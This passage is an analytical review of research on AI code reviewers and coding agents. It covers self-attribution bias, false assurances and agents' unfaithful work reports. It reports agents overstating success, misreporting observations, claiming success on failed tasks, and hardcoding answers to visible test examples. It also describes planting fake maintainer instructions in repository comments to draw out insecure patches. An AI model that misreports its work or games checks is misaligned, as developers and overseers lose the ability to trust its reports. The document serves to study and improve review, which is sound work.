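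The size of the benchmark limits what the null result can rule out. In Liu and Gao's pooled data for deepseek-chat, which cover 290 vulnerabilities, false assurances made the model miss 40 that it had found with true notes and find 16 that it had missed. At the same rates, 100 vulnerable samples would give about 14 losses and 6 gains (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.12), so a benchmark of this size would fail to detect an 8-point effect more often than not. It would probably detect a larger one, such as 15 losses and 3 gains (p = 0.008). The null result is therefore good evidence against effects as large as those in LLaMA 3.3, but weak evidence against effects of 5 to 8 points.

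Other work on security review from 2026 is less reassuring. An assertion that code was secure made the models tested less likely to detect flaws, though the effect was smallest in the strongest.

The most plausible reading is that strong models now resist bare assurances about familiar flaws, but that a smaller effect remains, which 100 samples can't reliably detect. A direct test would give the same frontier models both comments and specific claims about several hundred functions whose flaws require reasoning to find.

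### Labels, claims and reasons

These experiments vary different parts of what an author might write. Author labels identify who wrote the code, while "correct code" and "SAFE" are conclusions given without reasons. Those conclusions are most like completion claims such as "Done" or "All tests pass", and testing them shows little about how a reviewer would respond to an argument.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tests something somewhat closer to a reasoned justification. Its judges chose the better of two candidate programs, fixes or tests, while the prompt contained a cue that could favour either. The cues included chain-of-thought text, appeals to authority and claims that one version was a refinement. In two open Qwen judges, these cues often raised accuracy when they favoured the better candidate and sharply lowered it when they favoured the worse one. A GPT-based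 judge was also sensitive to the prompt. Adding a distraction lowered its accuracy on generated tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

This design is a limited test of whether an explanation makes a reviewer accept flawed work, because a judge that must choose between two candidates can favor the one with the better supporting text without judging it free of faults. A code reviewer usually sees a single patch and can reject it. One Qwen configuration also answered in the required format for only about 44% of the inputs, which makes it a poor stand-in for a working reviewer.

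Liu and Gao's false assurances are the most relevant to an author's reasons, because each is a specific claim about the code that, if true, would support accepting the code. But they come from a tool, and no argument connects them. An author's justification would also explain why the checks together make the patch safe, and a reviewer could confirm each claim and still miss a gap in that reasoning.

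None of these code experiments gave a reviewer a model's faulty patch along with the model's explanation of it, as JUPE did with wrong answers about images. Until someone runs that experiment, the best guess from code is that the effect depends on what the explanation claims. A justification for accepting a patch consists largely of assurances, which most of Liu and Gao's models checked less often than alarms.

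## Whether the cause is the author's words or the shared session

Several things could make a coding agent lenient when it reviews its own retry loop in the conversation where it wrote the loop, and its earlier reasoning is only one of them. A new session removes them all at once, so a team can't tell from better reviews in a new session whether to hide the author's explanation from a reviewer that took no part in the work.

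### What a new session takes away

| What the new session removes | What it is in the retry example | Does a separate reviewer of the pull request still face it? |
|---|---|---|
| The author's reasons | "Gateways usually handle duplicates" | Yes, if the description repeats them |
| Authorship | The six lines are in the model's own earlier message | No |
| Earlier commitment | The model has already said "Done" | No |
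| Long context | File listings, test logs, abandoned attempts | No |

The owner's request disappears too unless someone passes it on, though that takes away useful information and not a source of bias.

Authorship and commitment usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model that reviews a colleague's patch again after approving it in the previous round is committed to code it didn't write. A model can also write code without committing to it, for example by drafting three versions of a function and recommending none.

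### The same patch in a different message

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each marked as coming from the user or the model. To study self-attribution bias, Khullar and colleagues kept the patch the same and changed which message it appeared in.

They tested ten models on programming problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, choosing ones that a weaker model had failed to solve. Each model wrote one patch per problem, and the benchmark's tests showed whether the patch worked. The model then rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. The figures below appear to come from GPT-5 rating its own patches.

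| Where the patch appears | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a user's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In the model's own previous message | 0.92 |
| In the same message as the rating | 0.89 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In a new conversation, the model rated about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order, compared with 8 and 11 in 100 in the other two formats. If the ratings for passing and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width, the d′ values are about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7.

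This fall happened because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so some failing patches ended up rated above passing ones. An equal rise for all patches couldn't have caused it, because adding two points to every patch's rating leaves the patches in the same order.

Blind spots that author and reviewer share can't explain the fall either, since the same model reached 0.99 when it rated the same patches in a new conversation. That is very high for a reviewer that apparently only read the patches, which suggests that most of the failing patches were easy to recognise. The loss could be larger or smaller for subtler faults.

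The bias also didn't depend on a persuasive argument. When a model rated the patch in its previous message, the hidden reasoning behind that patch was no longer in the conversation.

Telling a model who wrote a patch made little difference to how risky the model rated it. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in new conversations. They told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale across the three conditions.

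Placing someone else's patch in the model's own message wasn't enough to bias its rating either. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own work. This comparison changes the judge as well as the authorship, but across many pairs of models, ratings were most inflated when the author and the judge were the same model. Perhaps a model recognises code it would have written. Either way, tests on saved patches by other authors would understate the bias.

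Changing how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating a patch's risk had no consistent effect on the bias. In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning. Khullar and colleagues think this may be because the extra text made the exchange look less like the one in which the model wrote the patch.

To get flawed code for the approval test, the researchers planted comments in the repository with fake maintainer instructions to use unsafe practices, such as building database queries in a way that attackers can exploit. They kept only the patches in which a model had complied, then asked models whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Every patch in this test was flawed, so the result may reflect general leniency.

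These conversations were all short, so self-attribution bias doesn't require a long context, although Khullar and colleagues didn't test whether hours of work in one session would strengthen it. A commenter on their forum post asked how much of the effect comes from the content appearing in the context twice and how much from the process that led to the first copy. The answer matters for deciding whether to withhold rationales, because the author's reasons are part of that process.

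### Errors that models correct for others

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, moved single errors between messages. In one version, the error is in the user's message. In the other, it is in the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The simplest example gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. A model that corrects the user but leaves the same error in its own reply evidently knows the right answer. Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

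blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply / share corrected in the user's message)

For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28.4% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 64.5%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't reason before answering was also 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and models trained to reason had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In most ordinary fine-tuning sets, the median example contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

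The gain was much smaller for mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected. When Tsui put these into a user's message, the models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the information to fix the rest, in which case a new session wouldn't help. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes every payment gateway drops repeated requests will probably make the same mistake in a new session.

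Tsui's main experiment inserted errors the model hadn't made, and their position in the conversation still mattered. In the test with GPT-5's patches, position made no difference to Claude. One likely reason is that Tsui's models weren't asked to check anything, whereas Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating. A request to review may have some of the same effect as "Wait".

### Standing by an earlier answer

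A model can also stick to a conclusion when the conversation contains no reasons for it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told Gemma how accurate another, fictitious model was, sometimes gave that model's answer, and asked Gemma for a final choice. They showed Gemma its first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

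Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden from it, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. When its own answer was visible and the other model's was hidden, Gemma never changed its answer. It switched more often when the other model gave the opposite answer, in 39.2% of cases with its own answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden.

The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then switched in 33.2% of cases when it could see that answer and 31.3% when it could not. Another model's bare answer had no detectable effect, which suggests that the bias came from Gemma's commitment to its own answer rather than anchoring on whichever answer came first. But in the security experiments by Shahriar and colleagues, the bare verdict "SAFE" did influence several models. That verdict was presented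 as coming from an automated analysis, which may carry more authority than another model's guess about a latitude.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, and asked for a final choice. Gemma corrected the error, which looked like its own, in 74.5% of cases. The blind spot Tsui describes may therefore be partly due to the lack of such a request.

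### Cross-Context Review and its revision

*Cross-Context Review* compares four complete ways of reviewing that a user might choose between. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors: a wrong fact, a contradiction, a problem in real use, a passage readers could misunderstand, and an omission. In one piece of code, a function for counting business days treated Saturdays as working days.

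Claude reviewed every artefact three times in each of the four ways, which gave 360 reviews. The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of findings that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds). With five planted errors per artefact,

F1 = 2 × correct findings / (all findings + 5)

A review that lists four findings, two of them correct, scores 4/9, or 44%. The results below come from the revised version of the paper. The p-values compare each method with a new session that has only the artefact, and are corrected for three comparisons.

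| Review | What the reviewer has | Precision | Recall | F1 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artefact only | The artefact | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | |
| Single self-review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| New session with the request | The generation prompt and the artefact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Second self-review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

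The original version claimed that the artefact-only review beat all three alternatives, and wrongly stated that this ranking held in every run. It tested only the first of the three runs, in which the artefact-only review scored 37.2%. That review scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the later runs, and another method came first each time.

Song also found a problem with one run of the single self-review. For 92% of its findings, the description appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that the model had produced them. The revision excludes this run, which had an unusually low score of 19.4%. Including it would make all three of the artefact-only review's advantages statistically significant. The records of the other runs contain no raw model output either, so those runs remain unverified.

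The revision also corrects a claim about Tsui's work. The original said the blind spot grew from 45.2% to 79.2% as tasks became more complex, but those figures don't appear in Tsui's paper.

The p-value of 0.057 is weak evidence of a difference. It was 0.043 before Song removed the doubtful run. Removing the run didn't change the data for this comparison, but it raised another p-value that the correction for multiple comparisons depends on.

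The new-session review's only remaining advantage is over a second self-review, and the instructions may explain part of it. The experiment's script prompted the model to look again and focus on parts it hadn't pointed out before. A model that followed this instruction might leave out errors it had already listed, and the scoring would count them as missed. In the first run, the first and second self-reviews together matched 53 of the 150 planted errors, while a second self-review alone matched about 34 on average. A fairer test would compare the combined total from two self-reviews with the combined total from a self-review and a new-session review.

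Language could also have affected the scores. Many of the artefact-only reviews were in English, while the self-reviews were in Korean. The program matched findings to planted errors by comparing the findings' wording with Korean descriptions, so it may have undercounted the errors that the English reviews found. But Claude may reason better in English, which would have raised those reviews' scores.

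Song acknowledges that the artefact-only reviewer also lacked the original request. When both conditions included the request, a new session showed no benefit, scoring 23.8% compared with 27.1% for self-review.

The planted errors may have hidden a real benefit. According to Song's logs, the model planted them in separate sessions, so the conversation before a self-review presumably contained none of the reasoning behind them. The reviewer wasn't judging its own mistakes, and results from Khullar and colleagues suggest that self-attribution bias is much weaker in that situation.

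A new session didn't clearly change which errors Claude noticed. To measure the overlap between two reviews, Song divided the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. The overlap was 59.9% between self-reviews and artefact-only reviews, and 52.2% between pairs of artefact-only reviews. If the earlier conversation had kept the reviewer from noticing particular errors, the first figure should have been lower than the second.

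### When someone else wrote the rationale

Both the author's words and the shared session can distort a verdict. JUPE's judges had no part in the author's conversation, but they accepted more wrong answers after reading the author's explanations. In the shared session, GPT-5 became worse at judging its own patches even though its reasoning was no longer in view. The two causes may also affect verdicts differently, since the explanations mainly changed the judges' criterion, while the shared session reduced GPT-5's discriminability. However, these results come from different tasks, and the session result apparently comes from only one model's patches.

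A single experiment could compare the two causes by having a model judge the same set of its own patches with and without its explanation, both in the session where it wrote them and in a new one. Existing studies cover all four combinations, but only separately.

| | Without the author's reasons | With the author's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| New session | Khullar and colleagues (patch in a user's message) | Cai and colleagues (questions about images) |
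| Author's session | Khullar and colleagues (patch in the model's previous message) | Song (single self-review, with planted errors) |

Neither Khullar and colleagues nor Song varied a rationale written by someone else. A reviewer that receives another agent's pull request in a new session hasn't written the code or vouched for it, so the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured should already be mostly absent. Their result is a good reason to move reviews out of the author's session, but it doesn't support hiding the pull request description from a reviewer that already works in a separate one.

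The case for withholding another author's rationale must therefore rest on experiments that change the text a separate reviewer reads, such as JUPE and the false assurances tested by Liu and Gao. When an agent reviews its own work, deleting its notes but continuing the same conversation would probably leave much of the bias. Asking for a rating in that conversation is tempting because it is simple, and cheaper because the model can reuse earlier computation.

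Long context is the least tested of the four causes. *Cross-Context Review* puts a typical working conversation at more than 50,000 tokens and a new review session at about 5,000. It also cites a study in which 18 models performed worse as their inputs grew. A long working session could therefore make an agent miss faults even if it had no tendency to favour its own code. A separate reviewer given the author's full trajectory could have the same problem, which is a reason to keep any rationale short even when the reviewer is meant to read it.

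## Coding agents' claims that the work is finished

A team can withhold an agent's plan and reasoning trace from a reviewer, but the reviewer will usually still see a claim that the work is done, in the closing report or the pull request description. This claim is probably the part of an agent's rationale that reviewers see most often. By the odds formula, the weight a reviewer should give it depends on how often agents also make it about unfinished work.

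### Reports checked against the record

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how often agents' reports are unfaithful in SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. After they removed out-of-scope or unclear reports, 435 remained.

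One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as faithful if the records supported it, including its scope and conditions. It counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went further than they did. The lack of a test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful. Claims that couldn't be settled from the records stayed unresolved.

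The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The published results for a detector, described below, imply that about one in five individual claims were unfaithful (484 of the 2,356 with a definite label).

Sampling error alone gives the 37% a range of about 33% to 42%, and there could be further problems among the unresolved claims. The developers in SWE-chat had also opted in to public logging, so they may not be typical. Yang and colleagues use the figure to describe their sample, not to estimate the rate for all of SWE-chat.

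### What the agents got wrong

The breakdown by type comes from a separate set of claims. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a developer challenged their reports. Some claims fell under more than one type.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its change and reported "Done", but had pushed to a different repository from the one the pull request used |
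| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent added four to-do files to a folder of six and reported 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed silent audio on one component, though nothing it had observed singled that component out |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent said a fix was "already on that PR", which had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

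These shares cover only errors that developers noticed and agents admitted, so they could be different among errors that nobody caught. A missing feature is probably easier to notice than a wrong explanation of why something failed.

In 110 of the claims that overstated success, part of the required work was missing. In another 71, there was some condition under which the code didn't do what the agent had promised. For example, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the search page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default never applied.

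In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in client. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should "start normally", but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterwards.

Most of the agents in these examples had done real work and cited real results. A reviewer that confirms the 225 tests ran has therefore checked only the true part of the report. Likewise, the retry loop in the online shop did pass its tests, but against a stand-in gateway that can't charge anyone. Developers needed an average of 4.3 further turns to deal with a disputed claim, and the agent spent a median of 5.6 minutes on it.

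### A detector that reads the record

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the record of the work up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, and compares each one with the record, using the four categories as a guide. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

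FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for spotting unfaithful claims and for passing faithful ones.

| | Unfaithful claims caught (of 484) | False alarms (of 1,872 faithful claims) |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 |
| Baseline | 289 | 78 |

The baseline, which resembles a reviewer model that gets everything it needs but only a general instruction, missed 40% of the unfaithful claims. In one case, it found no clear problem when an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", although the saved code loaded more entries only when someone pressed a button.

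FaithDetector had to judge every claim it identified, while the method it was compared with could mention only the worst problems. The researchers counted any problem that method left out as a miss, so it may have noticed some of the problems it was scored as missing. The comparison therefore can't show how much the categories themselves helped. The researchers also warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors as FaithDetector's judgments.

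### Descriptions that don't match the diff

A much larger study found far fewer problems. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and found that only 406 descriptions (1.7%) matched the code poorly. They gave each description a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

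The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file part checks whether the pull request changes the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests. The last part checks whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a poor match.

The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that they had judged by hand to be partly or wholly mismatched. The most common problem was claiming changes that the diff didn't contain (45.4%), followed by leaving out significant changes (22.0%) and using placeholder text (18.8%).

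Projects accepted 28.3% of the poorly matched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Accepted pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge if they were poorly matched and 16.0 hours if they were not. Both gaps shrink on closer analysis. GitHub Copilot wrote 58% of the poorly matched pull requests but only 11% of the others, and projects accepted its work less often in general. If projects had accepted the poorly matched pull requests at each agent's usual rate, they would have accepted 69% of them, so the mix of agents accounts for about 11 points of the 52-point gap in acceptance.

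The average merge times depend heavily on a few cases. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 poorly matched pull requests that projects merged. Its figures imply that those 112 took about 34 hours on average, compared with 13 hours for the well-matched ones it covers. The three missing pull requests must have averaged about five weeks. But Gong and colleagues found that both associations remained statistically significant after they controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

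Projects accepted just 3.4% of the Copilot pull requests whose descriptions poorly matched the code changes. This low rate suggests that many of the pull requests were unfinished. It doesn't show that reviewers caught false claims, because they wouldn't merge an empty diff even if its description were accurate. The researchers' advice that reviewers look for empty diffs and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) fits this reading.

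### Why 37% and 1.7% can both be right

Yang and colleagues compared claims with everything the agent had done, while Gong and colleagues measured whether a description resembled its diff. The closing report on the retry loop, "Checkout survives timeouts and nobody can pay twice," would probably count as a match under Gong's similarity score because it suits a small bug fix in a payment file. But if nothing in the record showed that the gateway drops repeated charges, Yang's annotators would label the claim that nobody can pay twice as unfaithful.

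One bad claim is also enough to put a report in the 37%, and the reports averaged nearly six claims with a definite label. The similarity score is for a description as a whole, and the 1.7% is meant to include only clear mismatches.

Errors in the score explain little of the gap. In a sample of 600 hand-labelled pull requests, it caught 54.8% of the clear mismatches, and 74.2% of the descriptions it flagged really were mismatched. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 2.4%. (They may not, because the researchers chose the sample to cover the range of scores.)

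The material also differs. A developer may correct an agent's mid-session report before anyone opens a pull request. The higher figure is more relevant to a reviewer who wants to know whether the work is finished, because a description can match its diff and still overstate what the code does.

### Complaints, commissions and failed tasks

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. These roughly 3,640 episodes occurred in at most 18% of the sessions. The count leaves out cases where the developer believed a false report or fixed the problem without objecting.

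Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But the overall rate of episodes fell in that period, so agents may not have misreported their work more often. The increase was also not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Misreporting is more common in command-line sessions, which came mostly from later months, and this could explain part of the trend.

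*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the harder task of building or improving other agents. The builders' records contradicted the claim of completion in 6 of 42 final reports on newly created agents and in 3 of 19 on agents they were supposed to optimise. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. In 13 of 33 runs that added features to an existing agent, the resulting agent also claimed outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. One declared its run complete although four of the five required kinds of output were empty in every test.

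*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claimed success on tasks they had failed. In simulated customer service, where a database shows what happened, agents did so in 45% of failures for an airline and 48% for a retailer, but in only 3% for a telecoms company. The simulated telecoms customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims, though one domain with 15 such cases isn't enough to establish that. In AppWorld, where coding agents operate apps for things like email and payments, agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failures where they recorded a verdict on their own work. The AppWorld results came from old models such as GPT-4o.

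These percentages measure how often agents claimed success when they had failed, but a reviewer who reads a claim of success needs to know how likely it is to be false. The airline agents failed 393 of 1,797 tasks and claimed success in about 177 of those failures. If they also claimed success on all 1,404 tasks they completed, about 11% of their claims were false. The claim would then be evidence of success, because it should lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance of failure from 22% to 11%. Two of the AppWorld agent designs recorded success every time they finished, so their records don't help a reviewer tell success from failure.

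### Whether model judges believe the claim

Advani also tested whether model judges could tell false successes from real ones in customer service. Five judges read the conversations under five different prompts. The best result was an AUROC of 0.640, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving three of the judges the full task specification didn't raise that maximum. The table shows three of the prompts.

| Judge | Whole conversation | Closing message removed | Only user requests and tool outputs |
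|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

According to the paper, the cause is confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent's wording was confident than when the agent admitted failing. This gap is weak evidence of bias, because an agent that admits failure has nearly always failed, and a sensible judge would take the admission into account.

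The table is also evidence against wording as the main cause. Removing the closing message raised the average AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.56, and removing everything the agent said raised it only to 0.54. These judges apparently couldn't tell from the tool outputs whether the task had succeeded, so they would have done badly whatever the agent claimed. The conversations did contain usable clues. A simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, although it was trained on labelled examples of the same kind of work.

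Experiments that change only the text give more direct evidence. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, which flipped roughly 20–25% of the verdicts. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's narration on web tasks raised false acceptances.

Ordinary messages about code seem to have much less effect. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) comes close to the experiment missing from the work on labels and false assurances, because its judges saw agents' real patches, including failed ones, with the messages the agents had written about them. The judges also saw each patch with an unrelated message by the same agent, which keeps the agent's general style but doesn't describe the patch. The first column of figures shows how the patch's own message changed false acceptance compared with the unrelated one. The second shows the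 change in Youden's J, the acceptance rate for successful patches minus the rate for failed ones.

| Judge | Change in false acceptance (points) | Change in Youden's J (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | −1.22 | +0.99 (−1.75 to +3.82) |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.24 | +0.09 (−2.61 to +2.67) |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.73 | −1.00 (−3.92 to +1.86) |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Adding the unrelated message made no clear difference either, so the judges didn't seem to respond to a confident tone alone. Based on the published p-values, false acceptance is unlikely to have risen by more than about 5 points for any of the three. By comparison, JUPE's plain justifications lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 points.

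The averages could hide differences between coding agents. The messages' effect on Gemini varied across the 21 agents more than chance would predict (p = 0.032), from 20 points fewer false acceptances to 11 points more. But this was one of several such tests, and each agent contributed few patches. A partial run with Claude was too small to be conclusive, with an interval from −4 to +5 points.

This is the most relevant result so far for code review, and it suggests that routine completion messages are unlikely to have a large effect, at least for these judges. It is compatible with Liu and Gao's finding that false assurances misled several models. Those assurances named a specific check in the code and came with a guarantee that the analysis was exact, whereas a message such as "Fixed the timeout bug, all tests pass" gives a judge that can read the patch little reason to stop examining it.

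### When the tests really did pass

Even a true report that tests pass may not establish that the work is finished. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces an example in a repair to Django, a framework for building websites.

Programs often hold back output and send it in batches. Calling `flush()` sends whatever is waiting, but in Django's output wrapper the call did nothing. The official test for the repair replaces the real output with a stand-in that records calls. In simplified form, it does this:

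```python
stdout.write("Working...")
stdout.flush()
stdout.write("OK")
assert underlying_flush.called
```

The model Qwen3-Coder left `flush()` unchanged and made every `write()` flush the output instead. The test passed because its first line had already triggered the call that its last line checks for. The explicit `flush()` in the second line still did nothing. The patch also made the program crash with any output that can write but has no flush function, which had worked before. Another model, Devstral, fixed the right function.

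| Version | Official test | Explicit flush works | Works with write-only output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fails | No | Yes |
| Official repair | Passes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Coder | Passes | No | No |
| Devstral | Passes | Yes | Yes |

"The test for this issue passes" would be true of both models' patches. A reviewer that reran the test would confirm the claim and still accept a patch that doesn't do what the issue asked for.

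In two of Gao's other cases, the checks the agent ran were too narrow. One patch corrected how Django sorts certain records but broke a documented rule for sorting related records. The other stopped the testing tool pytest from finding some warnings it had recorded correctly. Each patch passed the checks its agent had been asked to run but failed other tests already in the project. Running more tests wouldn't necessarily have exposed the flaw in the flush patch, which also passed all the additional official checks the study had selected.

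Passing a check can mislead in other ways. One agent in SWE-chat reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy" in production, but the health check had run on the previous version. In *AgentSWE*, 11 newly created agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples their builders could see, then averaged 9.9 on examples held back for the final assessment. One builder had written the answers to its two visible examples into the code.

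Gao's evidence covers 118 repair attempts by two fairly small open models on 31 tasks. The paper analyses selected cases in depth and doesn't estimate how often passing checks mislead. The flush case suggests that a reviewer can usefully ask whether any test an author cites would fail if the promised behaviour were missing. The official test would fail in that case if it cleared the stand-in's record just before the explicit `flush()` and checked it right after, before the next `write()`. The Qwen3-Coder patch fails this modified test.

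## What a reviewer model misses without the author's reasoning

Withholding an author's account does harm if the account would have helped the reviewer find faults that it otherwise misses. Luo and colleagues found that reviewers caught more faults when they could read what the coding agent had written. But the same text also gave them the user's request, which the other reviewers didn't have, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the agent's reasons.

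### How the study counted missed problems

Three coding agents, running GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each attempted the same 113 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, producing 339 implementations. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each implementation with the task description and with a reference solution that the agents never saw, and wrote 882 reference comments listing what was wrong.

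The researchers had tried a similar method on 100 pull requests written by people, comparing the first version of each with the version the project merged. The generated comments covered 81% of the 126 concerns human reviewers had raised. The reference comments are therefore fairly realistic. However, a reference solution is only one of the valid designs, so some comments may treat a different choice as a fault.

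GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed every implementation in two tools, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI. The three authors and two tools made six configurations. The measure was recall, the share of reference comments that a review matched. Two comments matched if fixing the problem in one would also fix most of the problem in the other.

| Condition | What the reviewer had besides the diff and repository | Mean recall | Change from diff only, lowest to highest configuration |
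|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | Nothing, not even the request | 23.03% | |
| Full trajectory | The request, all the agent's messages, tool calls and outputs | 25.87% | −1.08 to +6.76 points |
| Messages | The request and all the agent's messages | 29.03% | +0.54 to +10.70 points |
| Self-selected signals | The full trajectory, from which it picked out evidence before reading code | 27.83% | +0.54 to +9.36 points |
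| Evidence-linked map | A list of questions drawn from the full trajectory | 30.35% | +1.62 to +11.55 points |
| Code-first scrutiny | The full trajectory, after a first look at the code | 27.08% | +1.46 to +6.76 points |

Messages contains only the request and the agent's own account of its work: its plans, design rationale, assumptions and completion claims. It leaves out the commands and their results, so a reviewer reads "all tests pass" without the log. Advocates of withholding want to keep something close to this account from a reviewer, yet Messages raised recall in all six configurations.

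The full trajectory raised recall in only four of the six comparisons. In the other two, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its own code, and recall fell by 1.08 and 0.54 points. Its code had only 185 reference comments, so these drops amount to two comments and one comment, too few to be evidence of harm. Reviewers given the full trajectory left most of it unread, which may be why a shorter selection worked better.

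Luo and colleagues ran every condition three times on GPT-5.5's code in Copilot CLI. Recall averaged 27.14% with the diff alone and 36.71% with either Messages or the map. The gain was stable across runs, but this was the configuration where both views had gained most. The smaller gains in other configurations haven't been checked with repeated runs.

### The request came with the reasons

A reviewer with the diff alone had no description of the task, but GPT-5.6 Sol had one when it wrote the reference comments. Many of those comments are therefore probably about behaviour that the user asked for and the agent left out. In the retry example, a diff-only reviewer wouldn't know that customers must never pay twice. A reviewer with Messages would read that requirement first, and could find the double charge without learning anything from the agent's argument.

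Messages' six-point gain over the diff could therefore come mostly from the request, mostly from the agent's reasons, or from both. The other conditions don't separate the effects of the two, because they all included the request too.

Luo and colleagues found that 98.7% of the maps' 4,928 questions cited something in the record besides the request. The maps therefore used the agent's work, but this doesn't show that those citations led to the discovery of the additional faults.

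In one example, information from outside the request did provide a useful lead. FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, groups addresses into routers, which can sit inside other routers. The task was to add a setting for automatic replies to certain web requests. The setting can be on, off or unset, and an inner router left unset should use the outer router's setting. While the agent was working, a test failed because the wrong setting took precedence. The agent fixed the code, and all 11 tests in its targeted suite passed.

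Based on that history, the map included a question about whether the repair also worked for nested routers. The reviewer put one router inside another, left the setting unset in both, and switched it on only at the outermost level. The server refused the request because the code had changed "unset" to "off" when it first copied the inner router's routes, so the outer setting had no effect.

The lead here came from a test log and a repair. A team could give the reviewer both without the agent's arguments, since a failed test is evidence that something was difficult, whatever the agent later believed about it.

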